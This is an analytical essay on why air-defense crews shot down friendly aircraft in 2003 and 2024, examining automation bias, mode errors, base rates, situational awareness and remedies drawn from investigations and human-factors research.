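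The researchers think military training explains the cadets' better performance, but say they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task to begin with. They were also mostly men, all came from West Point, and took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools had become much more familiar. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, sex, age and AI background, but not for how West Point selects its students. Cadets also switched their answers about as rarely for a human analyst as for an AI, so they may just be less willing to change their minds.

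Cadets in the study switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets were trusting a claim about testing that had no bearing on whether the advice was right. Kahn and her coauthors take the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but it is less reassuring than they suggest. Patriot crews showed similar trust before 2003, when they believed that their system could tell an aircraft from a missile.

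None of these experiments tested a trained crew under fire. The participants in the two surveys sat alone at a screen, faced no danger, answered to no commander and could not kill anyone by mistake. The surveys also measured only errors of commission. Real crews have more training than the public, which may reduce the error, but they also have reason to fear that the missile on the display is about to kill them. The experiments show that people sometimes follow a machine's wrong judgment when they could have checked it, but they don't show how often a Patriot crew would do so.

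### Is "bias" the right word?

In the surveys, a participant who followed wrong advice usually had a picture of the airplane to check it against. The crew that shot down the Tornado had very little independent information. The label, the flight data behind it and the unanswered IFF challenge all came from their own system, and they had no direct link to headquarters. The Army had taught its crews to trust the system and had not told them about the misclassifications found in testing. The crew seems to have been misinformed rather than biased, because they followed the best information they had in the way their instructors had taught them.

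Hawley accepts much of this. He writes that the operators did what the Army had trained them to do, and he traces their shortcomings to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He still uses the term "automation bias," and there is a case for it. The term applies whenever people rely on a system more than its reliability warrants, whoever is to blame. By that standard the crews' trust was excessive, even if it was reasonable given what they knew. They could also have checked the label against the track's flight history, or waited for the system to correct it, as the RAF board thought it probably would have. A crew trained to expect wrong labels might have done one of these in the minute available.

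The defense works, but it makes the term so broad that it covers both a crew that ignores contrary evidence and one that never received any, and these problems need different remedies. Giving a crew the system's real error rates could show which problem it has. A misinformed crew would become more careful, while a biased one would keep following the label. The Army apparently never tried this before the war. In the Tornado case, the evidence supports the conclusion that the Army taught its crews to trust Patriot too much, but it doesn't show that these soldiers disregarded something they should have noticed.

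Overtrust explains the F/A-18 shootdown less well. After the Tornado's loss, some units put their launchers on standby, which people who trusted the system without question would not have done. The tactical director believed there was a missile when there wasn't, which may have been overtrust. But according to Hawley's later account, the director did not mean to launch anything, and the fatal mistake was misunderstanding what the launchers would do once they were ready.

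The Gettysburg's display had marked the two jets only as "unknown," so the crew were not following wrong advice. They may have put too much trust in an IFF display that they did not know was faulty, which would be an error of omission. So much of the investigation is blacked out that it is hard to say how much this contributed.

### Undertrust

Crews can also trust an air defense system too little, which is just as dangerous. Nine of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 destroyed ballistic missiles. A crew that routinely doubted the "ballistic missile" label would have let some of those missiles land.

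In research outside the military, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people preferred a human forecaster to an algorithm even after seeing the algorithm do better. Horowitz and colleagues report that people also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person when each made mistakes. A crew that trusts its system too much could therefore start ignoring it after one bad error.

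The standard military example is from 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and its officers had been warned of an attack that weekend. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They present the case as a bias against the automation, and the later West Point study goes further, stating that the crew rejected the system's output.

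The Vincennes shootdown is doubtful evidence of undertrust, because Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also write that the crew did not seem to recognize the information on their displays. Misreading a display under stress is different from deciding to distrust it. The case does show that a crew that misunderstands the situation can shoot down an aircraft by mistake even when the machine is correct.

The commanders' response to the F/A-18's loss in 2003 was a clearer case of undertrust. The Air Force began requiring its approval for every Patriot shot, even at ballistic missiles.

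Doubting the machine is sometimes right. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a satellite warning system reported five American nuclear missiles with the "highest" confidence. By his own account he had a funny feeling about the alarm, put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. The alarm was false, but in a real attack the same decision would have been a disaster. General advice to trust the machine less, or more, therefore doesn't help crews much, because they need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong.

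### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is to tell crews how often the system errs and in which situations. For example, a useful table would list how often the computer labels a jet as an anti-radiation missile when the jet descends toward a base behind the radar and sends no IFF reply. The argument for this remedy rests mostly on the history of Patriot, where testers knew about the misclassifications but operators did not. A warned crew would plausibly have been more careful, but nobody has shown this.

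The surveys offer only indirect support, since no participants received error rates for particular situations. General statements about testing had little effect on the public and a larger effect on the cadets. Horowitz and Kahn also found that such statements mattered less to people with low general trust in AI, because their existing attitude outweighed the statements. A published table of error rates could also mislead if the tests behind it left out the conditions of a real campaign, such as crowded airspace and several radars interfering with one another.

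Another remedy is for instructors to plant errors in training without warning the crews. In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that Patriot crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises," according to Hawley. A simulator could show a returning jet with a dead transponder, label it a missile and then let the crew see what they had hit. Such training addresses the problem Lyell and Coiera identified, because a crew that has seen the system fail has a reason to check it.

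Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Patriot operators now train on scenarios of this kind. They give no results, so it is impossible to tell whether the training has reduced errors. It could also go too far. If instructors make the simulated system wrong in half of the exercises, trainees will learn to expect that rate, and the experiments by Dietvorst and his coauthors suggest that people are quick to abandon an algorithm they have seen fail. To calibrate trust, the exercises have to teach crews which situations produce errors, and trainees need plenty of cases in which the alarming label is correct. (The drills that Patriot crews practiced before 2003 rarely called for this kind of judgment, which is a larger problem with their training.)

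Designers have also tried adding explanations of the machine's decisions. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested this in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, using recorded videos of search drones. On-screen text and icons explained what the drones had detected and why they had changed course. In some videos, a drone made a mistake. They analyzed responses from 78 crowd workers, who each watched one video of about 90 seconds, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five.

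Crowd workers answered only 23 percent of the questions about the mission correctly when a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it, compared with 62.5 percent for a video in which a drone correctly detected mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed the object was a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang concluded that explanations had made automation bias worse.

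Their experiment can't establish this, because it had no videos without explanations for comparison. The closest comparison is between two videos in which one of two drones was wrong. Workers scored 39.5 percent with brief explanations and 32 percent with detailed ones. This fits what the researchers suggest, but the groups were small and the difference could be chance.

Bias may not explain all the errors either. In the video with the imaginary person, 81 percent of the crowd workers checked the camera feed or said that they had wanted to, and many of the comments about that video were complaints that objects were hard to recognize. Some workers may therefore have looked for contrary evidence but been unable to make it out, which is a different problem from not looking. Still, the study gives designers good reason not to assume that an explanation will help a crew catch the machine's mistakes.

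Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest a different design, in which the display urges the user to inspect the video and confirm or reject the drone's report. They offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it. A 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite in the West Point study, found that the most effective designs got users to question the machine's output and verify it independently. That is better support than the other remedies have, although it does not come from air defense crews.

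A Patriot console might prompt the crew to check whether any other radar detects the supposed missile, or whether a friendly aircraft is due on that route. These checks take time, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang expect them to add to the user's mental workload. The crew also needs a source of information outside its own system. The battery that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, and had to go through a radio relay to ask another unit.

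## Not knowing how the system works

Checking an automated weapon's output helps only if the crew knows what to check. Operators need a mental model of the weapon, an understanding good enough to predict what it will do next and when it will be wrong. A Patriot operator has to know what a control will do in the current mode, which situations have caused the computer to make mistakes before, and what evidence a label on the screen is based on. This doesn't require reading the software.

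Poor understanding can cause a shootdown even when nobody overtrusts the system. An officer who doubts everything the computer reports may launch a missile by accident if they don't know that a certain order launches one.

### What "ready" meant in automatic mode

The order given before the F/A-18 was lost, "Bring your launchers to ready," is harmless in one operating mode but can be lethal in the other.

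| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Nothing can launch | A missile launches if an operator commands it |
| Automatic mode | The computer selects a target but cannot launch | A missile launches unless an operator stops it |

Human-factors researchers call this a mode error, in which a person does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The tactical director gave an order that suited the mode in the top row of the table, but the batteries were in the mode in the bottom row. If he didn't know their mode, a clear indicator on his console would have helped. If he knew it but forgot what "ready" would do, he needed a more explicit warning or a system that required confirmation before firing.

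Commanders had made the mistake more likely. The standby procedure they introduced after the Tornado's loss turned an instruction about launcher status into the decision to fire, and it was at most eleven days old. Hawley writes that users of a newly automated system should expect a period of debugging, in which they find out what it actually does. These crews had to learn a new way of running Patriot during a war.

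A confirmation step would have made the director's misunderstanding much less dangerous, but it would also have delayed the response to a real ballistic missile. It is less certain how far the misunderstanding explains the loss. The Defense Science Board (2005) wrote in the unclassified summary of its study of Patriot's performance in Iraq that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents.

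### Faults that testers had already found

The Army also failed to act on warnings other than the test findings on misclassified tracks. Hawley reviewed some 20 years of assessments and test reports to learn how the Army had missed its problems with crew performance. Many of these problems had appeared in the reports, but officials often dismissed them as isolated training issues that schools or units could fix later, and usually nobody fixed them.

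The Army's testing methods contributed to this. The Army classed soldiers' performance as "supportability," separate from system performance, so testers concentrated on hardware and software. They often relied on questionnaires to learn about the human side, but Hawley points out that operators who are new to a system's functions can't report problems they don't know exist.

The developers, meanwhile, assumed that operators would compensate for known classification errors, even though the Army was teaching those operators to trust the system. Nobody tested whether the operators could catch the errors.

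Hawley writes that users either did not hear about the problems or heard about them and took little effective action. Some units may therefore have received a warning, but a warning does little to help a crew with a minute to decide unless it changes their drills or procedures.

The Defense Science Board found that the IFF system's encrypted Mode 4 performed "very poorly" in Iraq, and that it had also performed poorly in many training exercises. Board members were puzzled that the problem had never received enough support to be fixed properly. A crew that knew how often friendly aircraft failed to answer an IFF challenge would have had good reason to be more cautious about treating an aircraft as hostile because it didn't answer.

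Misclassification came up in a series of tests, and it affected the most important information the system gave its crews. The criticism therefore seems fair, even though testing a large weapon system produces a long list of faults and the relevant one looks obvious after an accident. Hawley also criticizes his own profession, saying that the Army's human-factors specialists kept assessing Patriot as if people still operated it by hand and did not raise the alarm.

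### What the missile label rested on

The crew that shot down the Tornado could have judged the missile symbol better if they had known how many other things could produce it.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the criteria in Patriot's computer were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide and were therefore "very broad." The RAF board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Broad criteria are defensible in a weapon that the Army may send anywhere, because they make the system less likely to miss an unfamiliar missile. But more friendly jets will also meet those criteria, as the Tornado did.

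The crew's training had the same weakness as the software. It focused on recognizing generic threats, and much less on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms.

The label also already took the missing IFF reply into account. A crew that saw the missile symbol and then noted the unanswered challenge might have felt that two pieces of evidence agreed. In fact they would have been counting the same piece twice, though the published summary doesn't reveal whether the crew reasoned this way. If F stands for a missile-like flight path and N for no IFF reply, and the label requires both, then:

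P(missile | label and N) = P(missile | F and N) = P(missile | label)

Knowing N adds nothing once the label is there. A fresh challenge could still help if, for example, the first reply had been lost to interference, but not if the transponder had no power, as was probably the case in the Tornado.

### How many false alarms accompany each real missile

The value of a label also depends on how many of the tracks are real missiles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one track in 10,000 is an anti-radiation missile and the rest are friendly aircraft. The system flags 99 percent of the real missiles and wrongly flags one friendly aircraft in 1,000.

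Out of a million tracks, 100 are real missiles, and the system flags 99 of them. The other 999,900 are aircraft, and it flags about 1,000 of those. The system therefore labels 99.9 percent of all tracks correctly, but only about 9 percent of the tracks it flags are hostile, because false alarms outnumber correctly flagged missiles by about ten to one.

The general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem, is:

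P(missile | flag) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Here p is the share of tracks that are missiles (the base rate), s is the share of missiles the system flags, and f is the share of friendly aircraft it flags by mistake. Changing only the base rate changes the answer greatly.

| Real missiles among all tracks | False alarms per true alarm | Chance that a flagged track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 100 | 1% |
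| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | about 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | about 0.01 | 99% |

In this example, the flag multiplies the odds that a track is a missile by 990 (s divided by f). That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 9,999, so a flagged track is still probably not a missile. The flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about one track in 1,000 is a real missile.

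By the same formula, with one missile per 10,000 tracks, flagging every missile instead of 99 percent of them would barely change the 9 percent chance that a flagged track is hostile. Tightening the criteria to cut false alarms to one aircraft in 10,000 would raise that chance to 50 percent. If the tighter criteria also caught only 90 percent of missiles, the chance would still be 47 percent, but the system would miss ten missiles in every 100 instead of one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many such missiles the enemy has and how much damage each can do.

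Patriot's real false-alarm rate isn't public, but the Defense Science Board gives a rough base rate for 2003. It compares about 41,000 coalition sorties with nine engagements of enemy missiles and puts the ratio of friendly to enemy at 4,000 to 1, though dividing the two figures gives nearly 4,600. But one sortie could produce several tracks, and about 60 Patriot units were deployed, so the board thought there could have been millions of occasions on which a unit observed a friendly aircraft. With two million such occasions, an error rate of one in a million would have produced two wrong labels.

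American crews engaged ten targets that the computer had labeled ballistic missiles, and nine of them were. The only target they engaged that it had labeled an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. These samples are very small, but they suggest that crews had much more reason to believe the "ballistic missile" label. A crew told only to be skeptical of the computer would have doubted both labels.

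The crew that shot down the Tornado could not have worked out the base rate itself, because it fired in the first days of the war, before anyone knew how many anti-radiation missiles Iraq would launch. Intelligence staff could have given the crew an estimate and updated it as conditions changed. The base rate would rise sharply, for example, if enemy aircraft carrying such missiles took off. Even with a good estimate, a crew deciding whether to fire also has to weigh the harm from each kind of mistake and judge whether it can safely wait.

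### Rules that work until the unusual case

An average error rate gives little information about where the errors occur. Hawley considered Patriot's rules brittle, and brittle rules may work very well on the cases their designers expected but fail badly on a case that falls between categories.

A rule might label a track as an anti-radiation missile if it is fast, descending, heading for the radar and not replying to IFF. As long as every friendly jet replied, the rule would never mislabel one, even if the jet's descent closely resembled a missile's. After months of this, the crew would have good reason to think the system could tell jets from missiles. If a jet's transponder then lost power during such a descent, the rule would label the jet a missile, and the crew would see the same symbol that a real missile produces.

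The Tornado's loss fits this pattern. A person who knew that transponders fail and that jets descend toward that airfield every night might have concluded that the aircraft was probably friendly and waited. The computer could apply its criteria but could not check the result against this background knowledge.

Brittleness is hard to remove by adding rules, because designers must first think of the unusual cases the rules should cover. It is also hard to find with scripted tests. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in operational tests of Patriot software upgrades, especially when events departed from the plan.

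The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's largely automatic operation appropriate for heavy missile attacks, but found its software, displays and procedures poorly suited to the 2003 campaign, which involved few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft. Supervisors are there to handle situations that the rules can't, so they need to recognize those situations when they arise.

### The Gettysburg's failing IFF display

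The equipment on the Gettysburg no longer worked the way its sailors expected. The ship's IFF system had been failing on and off for weeks, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), and the strike group had done almost nothing about the faults.

Some watchstanders knew about the failures, but those on duty during the shootdown did not. They had taken over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, The Washington Times reports. Investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and the Link 16 network were working properly. TWZ reports that people had not properly reported the failures up the chain of command.

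This changes how strongly a missing reply suggests that a contact is hostile. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an enemy missile never answers an IFF challenge. If the ship's display shows 99 percent of friendly replies, a missing reply multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by 100. If a fault hides 30 percent of friendly replies, it multiplies those odds by only about three. A sailor who doesn't know about the fault will therefore overestimate the chance that the contact is hostile.

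A complete breakdown might have been safer, because sailors would have noticed that no aircraft was replying. An intermittent fault lets through enough correct replies to make the display look normal. In the Tornado's case, the likely fault was in the aircraft, and its crew didn't know about it either. In both cases, the missile crews could not tell from the missing reply alone whether the aircraft was an enemy or some equipment had failed.

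Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists the IFF malfunction among the reasons the jets appeared as "unknown," but also reports that no mechanical failures contributed. The two statements are compatible only if "mechanical" excludes electronics and software. A Navy officer told TWZ and other outlets that the IFF problem also affected other ships and needed a software fix.

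Not knowing about the fault only partly explains the shots. The investigators found "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly, according to The Washington Times. They also concluded that the captain could have understood and mitigated the equipment problems and the watch team's weak proficiency.

### What the services changed

One of the most direct remedies is to teach crews to question the system's labels. Hawley reported in 2017 that Army instructors were showing trainees how to query the system to check its classification and identification of a track. They had also added incidents like those of 2003 to the training, and the Army had increased oversight of decisions to engage. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system is not always right.

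He gives no figures on whether crews now catch more errors. The benefit also depends on what a query returns. A track's flight history may show that a supposed missile is flying like an airplane, but another report of "no IFF reply" only repeats information the computer has already used.

The Army also changed the software. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. An update called PDB-6 was supposed to correct many of the deficiencies the war had exposed. Hawley, who evaluated the human side of its operational test with colleagues, writes that simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent." Those conditions included dropped and incorrectly matched tracks.

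The test can't show how much of this the software caused, because the unit had not been trained well enough. But the Army Evaluation Center concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided for. An upgrade intended to reduce errors may therefore have made the system harder for its crews to understand. According to Hawley, the request to release the software mostly ignored these problems, much as officials had played down earlier test findings.

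There is less evidence that the Army adopted other remedies. It doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, as the RAF board's findings implied it should. Fitting the criteria to each campaign would reduce false alarms, but if the intelligence about the enemy's weapons were wrong, the system could miss a real attack.

Hawley's accounts of the Army's changes also don't mention a display that shows why the system gave a track its label. Such a display might have shown the crew that shot down the Tornado that the track matched a missile's flight path, that it had not answered in Mode 4 and that the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The crew would have seen that the system had already counted the missing reply when it labeled the track, and that one of their checks was unavailable. This seems useful, but the drone experiment by Agrawal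 and Cleland-Huang is a reason to test it on crews before relying on it. It is easier to justify warning a battalion officer that a launcher will fire as soon as it becomes ready, since the officer needs to know only what the next order will do.

The head of RAF Strike Command recommended modifying the Tornado so that every type of IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning. He also wanted a controller to challenge each aircraft's IFF after takeoff and confirm the reply. In May 2004 the Ministry of Defence said it was implementing the recommendations.

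The check after takeoff might well have saved ZG710, whose IFF may not have transmitted at any point in the mission. A cockpit warning would have helped only if the crew knew what to do next, and the board found that the instructions for flying without IFF were misleading.

The Navy has spent more than $55 million to correct deficiencies in Aegis since the Gettysburg shootdown and started 15 training initiatives, officials told TWZ. Software repairs take time, however, and crews have to work with the faults until the repairs are done. Requiring the outgoing watch to go through a list of current equipment problems with the incoming one would address the gap on the Gettysburg more directly. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote when he signed off on the investigation that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the strike group's equipment and its proficiency, and that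 an accurate assessment would have encouraged "a questioning attitude," Air Force Times reports.

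## Losing the picture of the airspace

A crew that understands its weapon well can still fire at a friendly aircraft if it doesn't know who is flying nearby. Researchers call this knowledge situational awareness. Hawley uses the standard definition, from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and two colleagues: perceiving what is in the environment, understanding what it means, and predicting what it will do in the near future.

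Endsley treats perception, comprehension and projection as three levels, each of which depends on the one before. Suppose a radar picks up an object descending toward an airfield. The operator perceives it by noticing its height, speed and course, comprehends it by recognizing it as a jet returning from a mission, and projects its path by expecting it to level off before landing.

All three shootdowns involved failures at more than one level.

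| | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | The crew saw little beyond its own radar picture and could not receive Mode 1 replies | The crew took a returning jet for an anti-radiation missile | The crew apparently did not expect the track's path to change soon |
| F/A-18, 2003 | The display showed a missile that did not exist | The tactical director believed an attack was under way | The director did not foresee that a ready launcher would fire |
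| Super Hornet, 2024 | The display left out some friendly IFF replies | The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed | The captain did not expect strike jets to be sent to defend the ships |

Some of these entries are inferences from what the crews did, and the F/A-18 row follows Hawley's later account. The levels still help in choosing a remedy, because a better data link helps a crew that lacks information but does little for one that misreads the information it has.

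### When the information never arrives

The battery that shot down the Tornado was there to protect ground troops from missiles. It was largely cut off because its communications equipment was still in transit. According to the Ministry of Defence, the RAF board thought this isolation might also explain why the battery had trouble getting the Mode 1 codes. The missing equipment may therefore have deprived the crew of both outside information and codes that could have helped them recognize the jet.

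The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew identify the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF wasn't working. This is plausible because IFF is only one way to identify an aircraft. The crew of a radar plane that had tracked the jet to Iraq and back would know it was friendly even without an IFF reply.

Even a battery with all its equipment might not have received that information. The Defense Science Board found that people tended to assume Patriot, Aegis and the AWACS radar planes routinely shared their data, but the links and the overall design for doing so were "simply not there." A battery could be "very much alone." Its closest connection was to battalion headquarters, and even that was sometimes weak. Rules may also have contributed. The board heard a briefing on a ban on moving data in and out of the theater and on the limits that Defense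 Department regulations placed on matching tracks, but its unclassified summary gives only the briefing's title.

The F/A-18 case shows why a connection to headquarters isn't enough. The mistaken order came from battalion headquarters, which isolated batteries looked to for a better picture of the airspace.

The Gettysburg had far more sources of information, but several were unreliable that night. The Link 16 network was especially important because a jet doesn't have to answer a challenge to appear on it. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, on the naval history blog Station HYPO, explains that each aircraft on the network automatically sends its position and identity in a message called a PPLI. A ship whose IFF has failed can still use these messages to recognize a friendly jet. According to TWZ, the investigators listed a problem with them among the cruiser's deficiencies.

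The three-hour Link 16 outage can't by itself explain why two jets were marked "unknown" when the cruiser fired. In the timeline given by Air Force Times, the network came back just after 9 p.m. and the cruiser fired at 11:25, more than two hours later. The outage may have caused the crew to lose track of which jets were in the air and what they were doing. The network may also still have been dropping messages when the cruiser fired, which could explain the "unknown" markings. Investigators found numerous losses of Link 16 in the days and hours before the shots.

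The reduced radar coverage could have had a similar effect. If the cruiser's radar lost the jets while the helicopter landed, they may have reappeared when full coverage returned as new tracks, with no history connecting them to the carrier's aircraft. The public accounts don't establish whether this happened.

The belief that everyone had landed was probably worse than any single gap in the crew's information, because it changed how they interpreted everything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clues on the display were 20 times as likely to come from a friendly jet as from a missile. A crew that initially thought the two equally likely would become about 95 percent sure that the contact was friendly. A crew that believed the jets had all landed, and put the chance of a straggler at 1 in 1,000, would raise it to only about 2 percent after seeing the same clues. This may be how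 so many trained people missed the "multiple data points" that The Washington Times mentions.

The crew that shot down the Tornado knew that their radio equipment was missing. The Gettysburg's crew, by contrast, thought they had a complete picture of the airspace, and investigators criticized people up and down the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's data, Breaking Defense reports.

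### Boredom followed by panic

Operators can also fail to use information on the screen because they have had nothing to do for hours. General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory in an email how to "establish vigilance at the proper time" in a job that consisted of "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He also worried about a "lack of cognizance" of what the displays were showing.

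Psychologists have studied the boredom of watching a display since the Second World War, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could keep looking for submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance During Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a dial one step per second and pressing a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26 to 28 percent in each later half hour. Most of the decline came early, so shortening a watch from four hours to two would not prevent it.

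Automation can make this worse. Hawley notes that operators of automated systems often have less to do from moment to moment but more status indicators to watch, and that staying alert in these conditions is stressful and mentally demanding.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, 1993) describes an experiment in which participants worked on two flight tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four fifths when it varied. People whose only job was to monitor the gauges did much better, which suggests that competing tasks were a large part of the problem.

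But loss of vigilance does not explain the shootdowns well. Mackworth's participants missed signals, and in later similar experiments false alarms often became rarer over a watch too. An inattentive Patriot crew would probably let a missile through. The crews in 2003 noticed the supposed missiles and reacted quickly, and the Gettysburg's crew had been fighting off drones and missiles that night, so their watch was not monotonous.

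Hawley takes General Vane's phrase "one minute of panic" to describe a crew scrambling to work out what is happening after the computer has been handling the engagement. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. People who have been removed from a task are slower to notice that something is wrong and to take over.

Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work and then failed. Those who had left the decisions to the system took longer to decide after it failed. They had taken in the information about as well as the others but understood it less well. Participants who had kept a share of the decisions did better.

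Linda Onnasch and three colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it made people worse at handling failures. This harm rose most sharply when the automation went from analyzing information to choosing what to do. Both of Patriot's modes go beyond analysis, since the computer recommends a shot in one and takes it in the other.

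These participants were mostly civilians doing laboratory tasks, so the numbers can't be applied to a missile battery. In the Tornado case, the published record doesn't show how long the crew had been on watch or how closely they had been following the air traffic before the alarm. The out-of-the-loop problem is a reasonable explanation for what the crew did in the minute they had to decide, but the evidence for it is mostly that their job was the kind that causes the problem.

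If the explanation is right, giving operators part of the work during quiet periods might help, whereas telling them to pay attention won't help much. For example, they could identify each aircraft themselves before the computer shows its label. A crew that did this would already know what normal traffic into the airfield looked like. The extra work would have to stop when many missiles arrived at once. Nobody appears to have published a trial of the idea with Patriot crews.

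### Does "low situational awareness" explain the Gettysburg's mistake?

The Navy's investigators concluded that the captain had low situational awareness and that his team in the combat information center could not help him regain it. "Low situational awareness" may only be another way of saying that he misjudged the situation, rather than the reason he did.

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker has criticized the concept of lost situation awareness for two decades. He and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that terms such as "complacency" and "loss of situation awareness" relabel an error without explaining how it happened. The reasoning easily becomes circular. Investigators infer from an operator's mistake that he lost awareness, then attribute the mistake to the lost awareness, so no evidence could prove the account wrong.

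In *The Danger of Losing Situation Awareness* (2015), Dekker argued that investigators are unfair when they say someone lost awareness, because they are comparing what that person knew at the time with what they themselves know afterward. People always have some picture of their situation, and the useful question is why it made sense to them.

Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to the earlier paper in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008). They argued that researchers can measure awareness separately from performance, so the reasoning is not circular. In Endsley's method, for example, an experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks where the other aircraft are and what they are about to do. The experimenter can score the answers without considering how well the person is flying. An operator can also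 understand a situation but choose badly, or misunderstand it and succeed by luck.

The reply works well for experiments, but it doesn't rescue most accident reports. Nobody froze the Gettysburg's displays and questioned the captain before he fired. Investigators had to reconstruct his awareness from statements, equipment records and the outcome, which is the situation Dekker had in mind. (Hawley's team worked in both traditions. It took its method for investigating errors partly from Dekker while answering a general who had asked about situational awareness.)

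Explaining the shots by what the captain believed requires evidence of his beliefs other than the mistake itself, and the investigation has some. Before the engagement he called his superiors about the reassigned jets, people on the cruiser thought that all the aircraft were back, and the watch did not know that the IFF was faulty. These details explain much of why two jets looked like missiles, and the term "low situational awareness" adds almost nothing to that explanation.

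TWZ quotes the Navy's investigators as judging the captain's decision "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. That judgment does not distinguish between information available somewhere on the ship and information that had reached him. If he did not have the information, he can be faulted only for not asking for it or not fixing the arrangements that were supposed to deliver it. The investigators seem to have partly recognized this, since they also wrote that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him.

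The finding about his team is more informative, but it combines two failures. Breaking Defense reports that crew members failed to spot red flags or voice concerns. Sailors who miss a friendly marking need a better display or more practice, while those who notice it and stay silent need a captain who welcomes interruptions. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command press release emphasizes the silence, citing a lack of forceful backup as a cause. Because so much of the report is blacked out, outsiders can't tell which failure was more common or whether anyone suspected that the contacts were friendly.

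### More people and more radars

After 2003 the Army tried to give Patriot crews something like a ship's combat information center by adding a Fire Coordination Center to the battalion command post. If the idea worked, the Army planned to move the decision to fire from the existing vans to the new center. Hawley writes that the Army was implicitly accepting that two people in a van could no longer run engagements by themselves. The new center had to improve the crew's picture of the airspace enough to produce better decisions in the time before a ballistic missile landed.

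The Army tried the center during the 2006 operational test of the PDB-6 software, but the result was inconclusive. The test unit was poorly trained, which made both the center and the software hard to judge, and crews lost their network connections at times.

The Army had modeled its center on the combat information centers of Aegis cruisers, but having such a center, full of people and data, did not stop one of those cruisers, the Gettysburg, from shooting down a friendly jet in 2024. Additional people help only if each one sees something the others don't and says so in time. They also create more handovers at which information can get lost.

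Adding radars creates a similar problem. When two radars detect the same jet, software has to match both tracks to one object, a step called correlation. If correlation fails, the jet may appear twice, perhaps once as a friend and once as an unknown aircraft. The crew could then conclude that the friendly jet had passed safely and that another aircraft was following it.

The Navy still has trouble with this kind of equipment. In March 2025 testers had the USS Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as the Gettysburg, track targets together with a destroyer over the Navy's shared radar network. They found performance problems in both Aegis and the network, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Testing also continued to raise concerns about the reliability of the Aegis displays and the SPY-1 radar. The details are classified, so it isn't clear whether these faults resemble the Gettysburg's.

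### Keeping track of friendly aircraft

Some of the proposed remedies are cheaper, because they make friendly aircraft easier to predict.

The RAF's proposal to check IFF after takeoff is the best supported, at least for the Tornado. Ground crews at the time checked only Mode 4, and only on the ground. A controller who found the fault after takeoff could have warned the batteries to expect an aircraft that would not reply. The check would not catch a transponder that failed later in the flight, and it would not have helped the Super Hornets, because the fault that night was on the ship.

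The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors, which are routes home for friendly aircraft that battery crews know about. A jet in the corridor at the right height and time is probably friendly even if its transponder is dead. Planners have to allow for the batteries' positions, which they had not done for the Tornado's return. The RAF board recommended closer coordination between the staffs who plan airspace use and those who run operations.

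Corridors have limits too, because an airfield defended by a Patriot battery can't route every landing around the battery. Damaged aircraft may be unable to stay in the corridor, and an enemy who learns where it is can send missiles along it. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, commanders changed the jets' missions in flight, so a plan based on a fixed schedule would have been out of date within hours.

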